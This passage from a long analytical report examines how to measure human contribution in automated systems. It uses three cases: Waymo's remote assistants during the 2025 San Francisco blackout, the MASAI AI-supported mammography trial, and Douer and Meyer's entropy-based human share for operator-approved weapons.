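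Waymo told Senator Markey on 17 February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles. About half the assistants were in the United States and half in the Philippines. In *Advice, not control* (2026), published the same day, Waymo gave the same numbers and added that its cars drove more than four million miles a week.

These figures give about 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo considers its actual ratio confidential, and the number of cars on the road per assistant is presumably lower, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Stumpf reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 by October 2026 and that Waymo planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would require about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer assistants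 per car because its software needs help less often as it improves.

The ratio is a weak measure of how much the cars depend on people. If each answer takes 20 seconds of an assistant's time, 70 assistants working without a break could give 12,600 answers an hour. The fleet drives a total of about 24,000 miles in an average hour, so the cars need an answer at most about once every two miles, but the published numbers are equally consistent with once every 200 miles.

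### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. The software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and for the first few hours the cars crossed these junctions without notable trouble. They passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

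The software also sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to cross. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose well above their usual volume, and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo had started returning cars to depots at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

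Stopping new rides did not clear the streets at once. The city received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m., according to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Reply Comments* (2026). One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire.

Emergency dispatchers also faced delays when they called Waymo's hotline for first responders. They made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

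Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answered requests in order might therefore tell a car to go while the car in front of it was still waiting for an answer. To clear such a jam, someone has to see the vehicles as a group, but Waymo's assistants answer requests one at a time.

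### Why the average ratio failed

A fleet can have enough assistants on an ordinary evening and too few in a blackout, as an example with invented request rates shows. Suppose 3,000 cars are on the road, each needs an answer every 20 minutes, and each answer takes 20 seconds. The cars make 150 requests a minute, and the 70 assistants can answer 210. If 300 of the cars then enter an area where the traffic signals are out and ask for confirmation every two minutes, the total rises to at least 285 requests a minute.

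| | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per assistant | 43 | 43 |
| Requests per minute from cars in the dark area | 0 | 150 |
| Requests per minute from all other cars | 150 | 135 |
| Total requests per minute | 150 | 285 |
| Answers the assistants can give per minute | 210 | 210 |

On the ordinary evening the assistants are busy 71% of the time. A single operator that busy would often keep vehicles waiting, but in a pool of 70 someone is nearly always free. If requests are independent, fewer than one in a hundred has to wait. A large pool can therefore supervise many more vehicles per person than one operator with a few drones.

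In the blackout, the backlog at first grows by 75 requests a minute, although nine tenths of the fleet is working normally. It eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then many cars are stopped at junctions. Waymo would need 95 assistants working without pause to keep up. If assistants answered requests in order of arrival, cars in other cities would have to wait too.

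The pool's advantage depends on the requests being independent, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. The same problem arises when one control room runs twelve reactors and an earthquake affects them all. A company planning its staffing needs to know how many requests one event could cause at most, and how quickly it can bring in more people or take vehicles off the road. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

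### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, and with that context the cars ask for confirmation less often. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents but could not say how many people it had hired. From July 2026, a California law requires robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

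Normally, a human assistant may confirm that a car can cross at a traffic light that has lost power. When a region is marked as having a large blackout, the software makes more of these decisions alone. This is a form of adaptive automation, but it is triggered by a power cut rather than by the assistants' workload.

Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars. If assistants almost always approved crossings that the software already judged safe, the check mainly added delay, and Waymo has lost little by reducing it. But if they often stopped cars from crossing at the wrong moment, the cars now have less protection on nights when junctions are unusually dangerous. Waymo did not say how many of the 7,000 crossings involved an assistant or how often the assistant said no, so the figure doesn't show whether the change is safe.

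Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars did behave largely as designed, and management could have suspended the service earlier. But the design was also part of the problem, because it let a car waiting for an answer stay at a junction long enough to block the road. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings argued more broadly that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

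### What intervention counts can tell us

Regulators and companies often judge how autonomous a vehicle is by counting human interventions. The figures from the blackout show how much that count depends on its definition.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Stops of at least 120 seconds in the affected area | 1,593 |
| Waymo cars in the affected area | 829 |
| Cars retrieved by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks | 62 |
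| Separate incidents reported to the city | 42 |
| Cars moved by first responders, according to Waymo | 2 |
| Incidents in which first responders moved cars, according to the city | at least 4 |

Robotaxis stopped more than 1,500 times. KQED reported this as the number of cars, but some cars stopped more than once. The city's count of 42 incidents is probably too low, because its staff had little time for paperwork during the emergency. That is still seven times the six incidents reported on the previous Saturday.

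The largest number, 1,593, is also hard to interpret. The Public Utilities Commission defines a *stoppage event* as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the help was necessary, and that the total may include cars held up by ordinary traffic. The total also excludes shorter stops, such as a car blocking a junction for 110 seconds, and counts a 40-minute stop that blocks an ambulance the same as a two-minute stop. The city therefore wants Waymo to disclose the length and location of each stop. Waymo at first treated even the total as confidential, but published it three weeks later.

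California's testing rules defined a *disengagement* as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. A car that follows an assistant's advice stays in autonomous mode, so these exchanges don't count as disengagements. A car without a driver on board also has nobody to take over in the usual sense.

A company that reports miles between interventions can choose among similar definitions of an intervention. If a hypothetical fleet drives 100,000 miles and sends 2,000 requests for help, counting every request gives 50 miles between interventions. Counting only the requests that an assistant answers would give a much higher figure if the fleet's software resolved the vast majority of requests first, as Waymo says its own does.

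| Definition of an intervention | Number | Miles between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| The car asks for help | 2,000 | 50 |
| An assistant answers before the car resolves the question | 400 | 250 |
| The answer changes what the car does | 100 | 1,000 |
| Someone goes out to move the car | 10 | 10,000 |

The same fleet looks 200 times as independent under the last definition as under the first. If Waymo programs its cars to send fewer requests about traffic lights that are out, the miles between requests will also increase, even if the software is no better at crossing junctions.

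All seven companies that Markey asked refused to say how often their assistants intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not important for understanding how well its software performs. This is partly right, because many requests don't result in an intervention. But the number matters for staffing, and the blackout showed that staffing can affect whether an ambulance gets through. The second definition in the table would be the most useful for staffing decisions, because it counts only the requests that take up an assistant's time.

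None of these counts measures causal responsibility. An assistant who approves a crossing that the car would have made safely anyway takes part in the decision but changes only its timing, while one who stops a car from pulling out in front of a fire engine may prevent a crash. Each of these counts as one answer, as does the wrong advice about the school bus.

To measure the assistants' contribution, a company would have to record the software's plan before each answer arrived, then work out what would have happened if the car had followed it. Suppose assistants answered 1,000 requests and changed the car's plan in 20 cases, preventing two collisions but causing one with bad advice. Their net contribution would be one collision avoided, which the company could not calculate from the number of answers or changed plans alone. A simulation could estimate such figures for simple crossings, though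 it would have to predict how other drivers would have reacted.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the real question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Crash records can help answer this without separating the car's contribution from the assistant's. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas, a figure that includes any effect of its assistants. But it would not include the ambulance's 40-minute delay, because that delay did not require a Waymo car to crash.

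## Breast cancer screening: what a randomised trial can measure

Waymo's crash statistics compare its cars with human drivers, who may travel at different times and on different roads. In a randomised trial, chance decides which arrangement each person gets, so any other differences between the groups should be due to luck. A randomised trial in Sweden compared two ways of dividing the reading of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) between radiologists and software.

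European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Each decides whether to clear the woman or recall her for more tests, and two radiologists can settle a difficult case at a consensus meeting. Double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading in a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. But it takes twice as many readings, and many countries have too few breast radiologists.

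Even two readers miss some cancers. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of the last one, and it usually has a worse prognosis than a cancer found at screening. In about 20% to 30% of interval cancers, the earlier mammograms show highly suspicious signs when researchers review them.

### How the trial changed the reading

In the AI group of the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Unlike the referral index in the radar experiment, this rule does not depend on how busy the radiologists are.

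The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists saw the score from the start, read the images without the marks and then looked again with the marks. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

The hospital's image archive assigned each examination to a group at random after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the radiographer nor the woman knew which group she was in. The 16 radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

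### Cancers found and cancers missed

Lång and colleagues published a safety check on the first 80,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection figures for all the women come from a 2025 paper that Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

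| Result | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| True positive rate | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Women recalled, first 80,000 | 2.2% (2.0–2.3) | 2.0% (1.9–2.2) |
| Readings, first 80,000 | 46,345 | 83,231 |

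The AI group had 44% fewer readings, including those at consensus meetings. Nobody measured the time this saved, which could be less than 44% if a radiologist reading alone takes longer over each examination.

The main question was whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method may be, then test whether they can rule out a larger difference. The margin was 20% more interval cancers, or a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the new arrangement passed, though it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

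The same interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI-supported reading leads to fewer interval cancers. ecancer, a medical news site, nevertheless reported that AI-supported reading "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Roughly 82 women in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other had interval cancers, a difference that could easily be chance.

The evidence that radiologists found more cancers at screening in the AI group is much stronger (ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). How much the women gained is less clear. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them can lead to unnecessary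 treatment. Of the 41 extra cancers among the first 80,000 women, 22 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never do.

The true positive rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Finding a harmless cancer raises the rate as much as finding a dangerous one, so the rate cannot show which kind screening found. According to Sánchez, none of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

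The radiologists in MASAI all worked at one centre and used one type of mammography machine, and most were experienced, so other programmes may get different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined MASAI with two other prospective trials and found a detection ratio of 1.13, with a wide confidence interval (0.83 to 1.55). Five non-randomised studies gave 1.22 (1.08 to 1.37), but differences between the women or clinics could explain part of that.

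### One effect with several possible causes

Randomisation identifies the effect of replacing the whole old division of work with the new one, which is the figure a screening programme needs if it plans to copy the MASAI arrangement. But the trial changed at least four things at once: the software decided how many radiologists read each examination, it marked suspicious areas, radiologists saw a risk score, and they were instructed to recall most women in the top 1%.

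Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to be more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. Radiologists may therefore have found the extra cancers because of the marks, this shift in suspicion, or both. Most women no longer had a second reader, which may have led to some missed cancers, but the other changes more than made up for any that were missed.

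This matters to a clinic that wants only part of the package. If the marks produced the whole gain, a clinic could keep two readers, add the marks and expect a similar improvement. If the clinic used the software only to reduce the number of readings, it might find fewer cancers than before.

The scores of the cancers found do not settle the matter either.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
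|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The software put most of the detectable cancers in the top group. But examinations in that group also had two readers, marks and a high-risk warning. An examination with a score of 3 had one reader, no marks and a reassuring score, so a cancer in it was more likely to go unnoticed and be left out of the table.

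### Trial arms that would separate the causes

Two more groups would separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks. In one, two readers would examine every mammogram with the software's marks, and in the other, the software would route the mammograms but the readers would not see its marks. The table gives cancers found per 1,000 women. The two figures in bold are from MASAI and the other two are invented.

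| | No marks | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every examination | **5.0** | 6.2 |
| One or two readers, depending on the score | 4.8 | **6.4** |

In this example, the marks add 1.2 detected cancers per 1,000 when everyone has two readers and 1.6 when the software does the routing. Routing lowers detection by 0.2 per 1,000 without the marks and raises it by 0.2 with them. The credit for each part depends on which one we add first. Shapley values, a method from game theory, address this by averaging over the possible orders. If the invented figures were 5.0 and 6.4 instead, the marks could add nothing and routing could produce the whole gain, while MASAI's own results would be the same.

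A fifth group could have the routing and the marks but no visible scores, to show how much the scores influence radiologists. The software would have to put all the examinations in one list, because a separate single-reading list would reveal which ones scored below 10. In a sixth group, a random 7% of examinations could get a second reader, the same share that scored 10 in MASAI. This would show how well the software selects examinations for a second reading, much as the comparison with random referral did for selection in the radar experiment.

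A trial that measured how much the effect of the marks depends on the routing would be very large. It would need about four times as many women as a trial that measured the average effect of the marks with the same precision.

Some study designs are cheaper than a randomised trial but give less complete evidence. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the software acted as an independent third reader and could send an examination to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the software's results, so these could not influence their first readings. The three readers together did better than the usual two.

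Researchers can also rerun old examinations under new rules. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* used Danish data to compare three arrangements this way. When the software disagreed with a radiologist and nobody had originally settled the case, the researchers had to simulate the decision. A rerun cannot show how radiologists would have read the images if they had seen a score.

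### The person, the machine and the pair

Separating the software's two jobs still would not show how much the radiologists contribute. That requires measuring the performance of the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these measurements to distinguish *human augmentation*, in which the pair does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, in which the pair does better than both the person alone and the machine alone.

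They illustrate the difference with an experiment in which people judged hotel reviews and bird photographs with help from an AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair minus person | Pair minus the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI would have done better on the hotel reviews without the person. A researcher who left out the AI-alone baseline would miss this and conclude that its help was more useful for hotel reviews.

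MASAI includes only one of the three baselines, which is reading by two radiologists. It doesn't test one radiologist alone or the software alone, though the published figures allow a rough estimate for the software. If the clinic had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have recalled 7.2% of the AI group and found at least 5.2 cancers per 1,000 women. That is about the same detection rate as two radiologists achieved among the first 80,000 women, but with more than three times as many recalls.

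On this estimate, much of the radiologists' contribution was to clear women whom the software had scored as high risk. They recalled only 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10. Even in the top 1%, where their instructions favoured recall, they recalled 189 of 490. They also found 36 cancers among examinations with lower scores. But some of the women they cleared may have had cancer, so the software alone might have found more cancers than estimated here.

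The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* gives a better idea of how the software and the radiologists each perform alone. It covers 249,402 screenings and 2,033 cancers. The first radiologist to read each image flagged 1,291 of the cancers, and the software flagged 1,273 when its cut-off was set to give the same false positive rate. They often flagged different cancers. The radiologists flagged more of those found at screening (1,252 against 1,156), and the software flagged more of those that became interval cancers (117 against 39).

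Both comparisons are somewhat unfair, because the original radiologists' decisions determined which cancers counted as found at screening and which as interval cancers. Still, the radiologists and the AI made different mistakes, so a pair could do better than either alone.

### Do pairs beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs of a person and an AI usually do not outperform the better of the two working alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

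The average combines two very different results. When the person alone outperformed the AI alone, the pair did better than either (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

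Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis is therefore very weak evidence about function allocation, though it is good evidence about people who take advice from an AI.

More recent studies mostly agree. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and analyse experiments involving generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human–AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results included the AI alone, so most of this research could not have shown whether there was synergy. Pairs did better when they divided the work, for example into separate subtasks,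 but the experiments differed in other ways that could explain this.

The same gap appears in diagnosis with language models. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Better design may help. In another randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used a version of GPT customised for collaboration scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources.

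*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-examined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis, suggests when human–AI pairs can do better. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when participants also learned whether their answers were right, and with negative synergy when they did not. Radiologists soon learn the result of a recall, but they may not learn of a missed cancer for two years, if at all.

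*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. People working with GPT-4o did better than either the people or the model alone. Even a weaker model, which scored 39% alone against 55.5% for the people, raised their performance by about 16 percentage points. But in a second dataset, people received AI advice they could not discuss, and on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. A mark on a mammogram is closer to this second kind of help, because the radiologist cannot discuss it with the system.

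### Loss of skill

Critics worry that radiologists who always have AI will become worse at reading scans without it. Sánchez found only one study in any medical field that tested this directly. It examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres, where doctors searched the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

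The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. It was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. It also does not show whether the loss lasts. The loss can be weighed against the benefit while the AI is running, which raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial. A loss of unaided skill is most harmful when the system is unavailable or wrong.

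MASAI cannot show whether using AI weakens radiologists' skill at reading mammograms. Because the radiologists rolled a die before each session, they probably read without AI in about half their sessions, which is close to the regular hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended. Radiologists at a clinic that used AI in every session would not get that practice. And if the AI sessions did weaken the radiologists' skills, the control group's images would also have been read less well, because the same people read them.

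### Rare errors

The other worry is that radiologists will follow the software when it is wrong. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced rated correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would, so the radiologists had less reason to trust the advice than they would at work.

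An AI's failure to mark a cancer can also mislead readers. Ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, their median true positive rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it.

These results are compatible with MASAI's better overall performance. Suppose software misses 10% of cancers, and the lack of a flag lowers radiologists' true positive rate on those cancers by 32 percentage points. That lowers the overall rate by 3.2 points. A gain of more than about 3.6 points on the other 90% would still raise the average, but women with the kind of cancer that the software misses would be worse off.

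In MASAI, those women would mostly be among the 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 examinations in this group, so they had little reason to expect cancer when reading these mammograms. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. In MASAI, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for the rest, although many of these cancers may not have been visible.

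The final interval cancer rate includes any such misses during the trial, and it did not exceed the allowed margin. This is the best evidence against the critics, but it applies to one version of the software and one type of machine, and a later update could introduce a new fault. A fault that never occurred among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group could still affect one woman in 18,000, or more than 50 a year in a programme that screens a million women annually.

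Individual doctors are unlikely to notice a fault like this. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. A screening programme could look for similar failures by having two radiologists read a random sample of low-scored examinations without AI. At the rate in MASAI, they would find only about two cancers in 10,000 of these examinations, so the check would reveal a large failure but could easily miss a small one.

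## Weapon systems that need human approval: calculating the human share

Researchers can randomly assign women to different ways of reading mammograms, but they can't test ways of choosing targets on real people, so they have to use models, simulations and records to estimate how much an operator contributes to a weapon's decisions. This contribution matters because governments often respond to worries about autonomous weapons by promising that a person will stay involved. US policy, for example, requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

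Douer and Meyer argue that these promises can mislead, because the person may still have little influence on what the weapon attacks. They propose using the mathematics of uncertainty to calculate that influence.

### From a coin to a human share

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is, in units called bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 95% of the time, we can usually guess the result, and the entropy is only 0.29 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. For an outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability *p*, the formula is

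*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Now let *Y* be the machine's label for an object ("target" or "harmless") and *Z* the outcome (the weapon attacks it or spares it). *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know the label. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once they know it. Douer and Meyer define the human share as the ratio:

human share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

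The human share is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, since the outcome can then be predicted with certainty from the label, and 1 if the label doesn't help predict the outcome. In the model, only the machine and the operator affect the outcome, so any uncertainty that remains once the label is known must come from the operator.

Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator overrides both labels equally often. The weapon still attacks half of the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If the operator overrides the machine 5% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is that of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, so the share is 0.29.

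| Operator departs from the machine | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | 0 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 1 |

The share is therefore much larger than the percentage of decisions the operator changes. It also depends on how often the machine labels an object as a target. If it does so for only 10% of objects and the operator still departs from each kind of label 5% of the time, the share is 0.49 instead of 0.29, because the outcome was less uncertain to begin with.

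### A weapon that waits for approval

In Douer and Meyer's main example, a weapon scans an area that contains targets and harmless objects that resemble them. The operator must authorise any attack on an object that the machine labels a target, and can also order an attack on an object it labels harmless, so the operator always makes the final decision. The operator and the machine observe different features of each object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signals.

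*Sensitivity* measures how well the operator or the machine can tell targets from harmless objects. Targets score higher on average on the feature being observed, but the two sets of scores overlap. Sensitivity is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations. An observer with a sensitivity of 0 can only guess, while one with a sensitivity of 3 makes fairly few mistakes. A rational operator combines their own observation with the machine's classification, attacking on weaker evidence when the machine classifies an object as a target and requiring much stronger evidence when it classifies the object as harmless.

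In one of their settings, a fifth of the objects are targets, and a mistake about a target is weighted 1.5 times as heavily as a mistake about a harmless object. If we apply their formulas to 1,000 objects, with a sensitivity of 2 for the machine and 1 for the operator, the machine labels 193 objects as targets. The operator refuses to attack about 15 of these and attacks about 7 objects that the machine did not label as targets.

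| | Machine alone | With the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked, out of 200 | 139 | 138 |
| Harmless objects attacked, out of 800 | 54 | 47 |

The operator overrules the machine 22 times in 1,000, which gives a human share of about 20%. Douer and Meyer found that the share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and to nearly 0 once the machine is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% if both are good and 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator can see.

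The human share is often low because the operator is behaving sensibly. A person with weaker evidence than the machine should usually agree with it, so an operator with the final word on all 1,000 objects has good reason to overrule the machine on only 22. The main exception is when the machine's designers and the operator weigh mistakes very differently, which gives the operator reason to distrust even an accurate machine. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share can then rise from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%.

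Even when the human share is low, the weapon may do worse without the operator. In the example, the operator prevents a net seven attacks on harmless objects, which could be buses.

In Douer and Meyer's model, the human share is the same whether an operator must approve each attack (level 5 on the ten-level scale) or can only veto it (level 6). Many people consider this difference important, but in the model it changes only which choice requires pressing a button. The operator has the same information either way and always has time to use it, so the weapon attacks the same objects.

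Approval and veto are no longer equivalent if the operator can run out of time. Suppose the machine labels half of the objects as targets, and the operator agrees with every label but fails to respond to 10% of the target alerts. If the weapon attacks only with approval, it does not attack those objects, and the human share is 0.24. If it attacks unless vetoed, it attacks them, and the share is 0. The share is higher with approval only because the operator missed some alerts.

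### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

The model gives the share of an ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares real people with this ideal in two laboratory experiments with students in Tel Aviv.

The 60 participants in the first experiment acted as quality inspectors. They saw one rectangle at a time and decided whether it came from a batch of intact items, which were shorter on average, or a batch of defective ones. A red or green square showed an automatic system's classification of the item. Participants gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

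The researchers made half of the participants weak inspectors, with a sensitivity of 1, by giving them batches of very similar lengths. The rest were strong inspectors, with a sensitivity of 2.3. Everyone worked through 100 items with a weak system (69% of items classified correctly) and 100 with a strong one (87%). The first 50 items with each system were mainly for practice.

In the second experiment, 30 weak inspectors used two strong systems. One weighed mistakes the way the participants did. The other was overcautious, flagging nearly every defective item but also 65% of the intact ones.

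The table compares the share calculated for an ideal participant, the average share observed in people's choices, and how much participants felt they had contributed. The last figure is the average of three ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant and system | Calculated | Observed | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak participant, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak participant, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
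| Strong participant, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong participant, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: weak participant, strong system | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: weak participant, overcautious system | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The observed and calculated shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions. But correlation doesn't measure how close the shares are in size, and weak participants with a strong system had nearly four times the calculated share. The second experiment reproduced this result. According to the model's formulas, an ideal weak participant with a strong system would overrule it on fewer than 2 items in 100. An observed share of 46% corresponds to overruling it on roughly 10 in 100.

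These participants overestimated their own ability, which made them less accurate. Their combined sensitivity with the strong system was 2.0, lower than the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Keeping a person involved can therefore raise the human share and make the decisions worse.

People's sense of their contribution closely followed the observed shares, but it depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had actually contributed. Douer and Meyer worry that operators who correctly feel unimportant may stop trying, or interfere more than they should.

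The participants learned after every item whether they had been right. People who approve attacks may wait months to find out, or never find out, so they could be much worse at judging the machine and themselves.

### What the share cannot distinguish

An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 1, the highest possible. The share is 0 when the machine's label predicts the outcome perfectly. This happens with an operator who examines every object carefully and agrees with the machine each time because it is right, one who approves every recommendation without looking, and one who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends.

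The share also gives no extra weight to important decisions. If a machine makes one disastrous mistake in every 10,000 decisions, and the operator catches each such mistake and otherwise agrees with the machine, the share is less than 0.002.

Douer and Meyer's partial reply is that the calculated share describes a rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is, and such a person wouldn't toss a coin. They also accept that an operator who always agrees with the machine has a share of 0, because the outcomes would have been the same without that person. They describe the share as a measure of involvement and don't recommend a particular level.

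The reply works for the calculated share but not for the observed one, which comes from what people actually do. It also makes the share less useful to regulators. Douer and Meyer suggest using the share to judge whether human control is meaningful, because meaningful control requires some influence on outcomes. A share near 0 is a good reason to question the operator's purpose, but a high share is evidence of good control only if somebody also checks whether the operator's departures were right.

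They state several other limits. The method requires stable conditions, so it does not suit an operator who is still learning or getting tired. If conditions are changing, they suggest repeating the calculation at intervals to see whether the share settles. The method also requires the probabilities of each label and each response, which may be unknown for a new weapon. In that case, they suggest trying a range of values, and note that a rough ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the operator's is often enough to narrow down the share. The method also omits time pressure, which they leave to future work, though it may matter most for many weapons.

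### Pivotality

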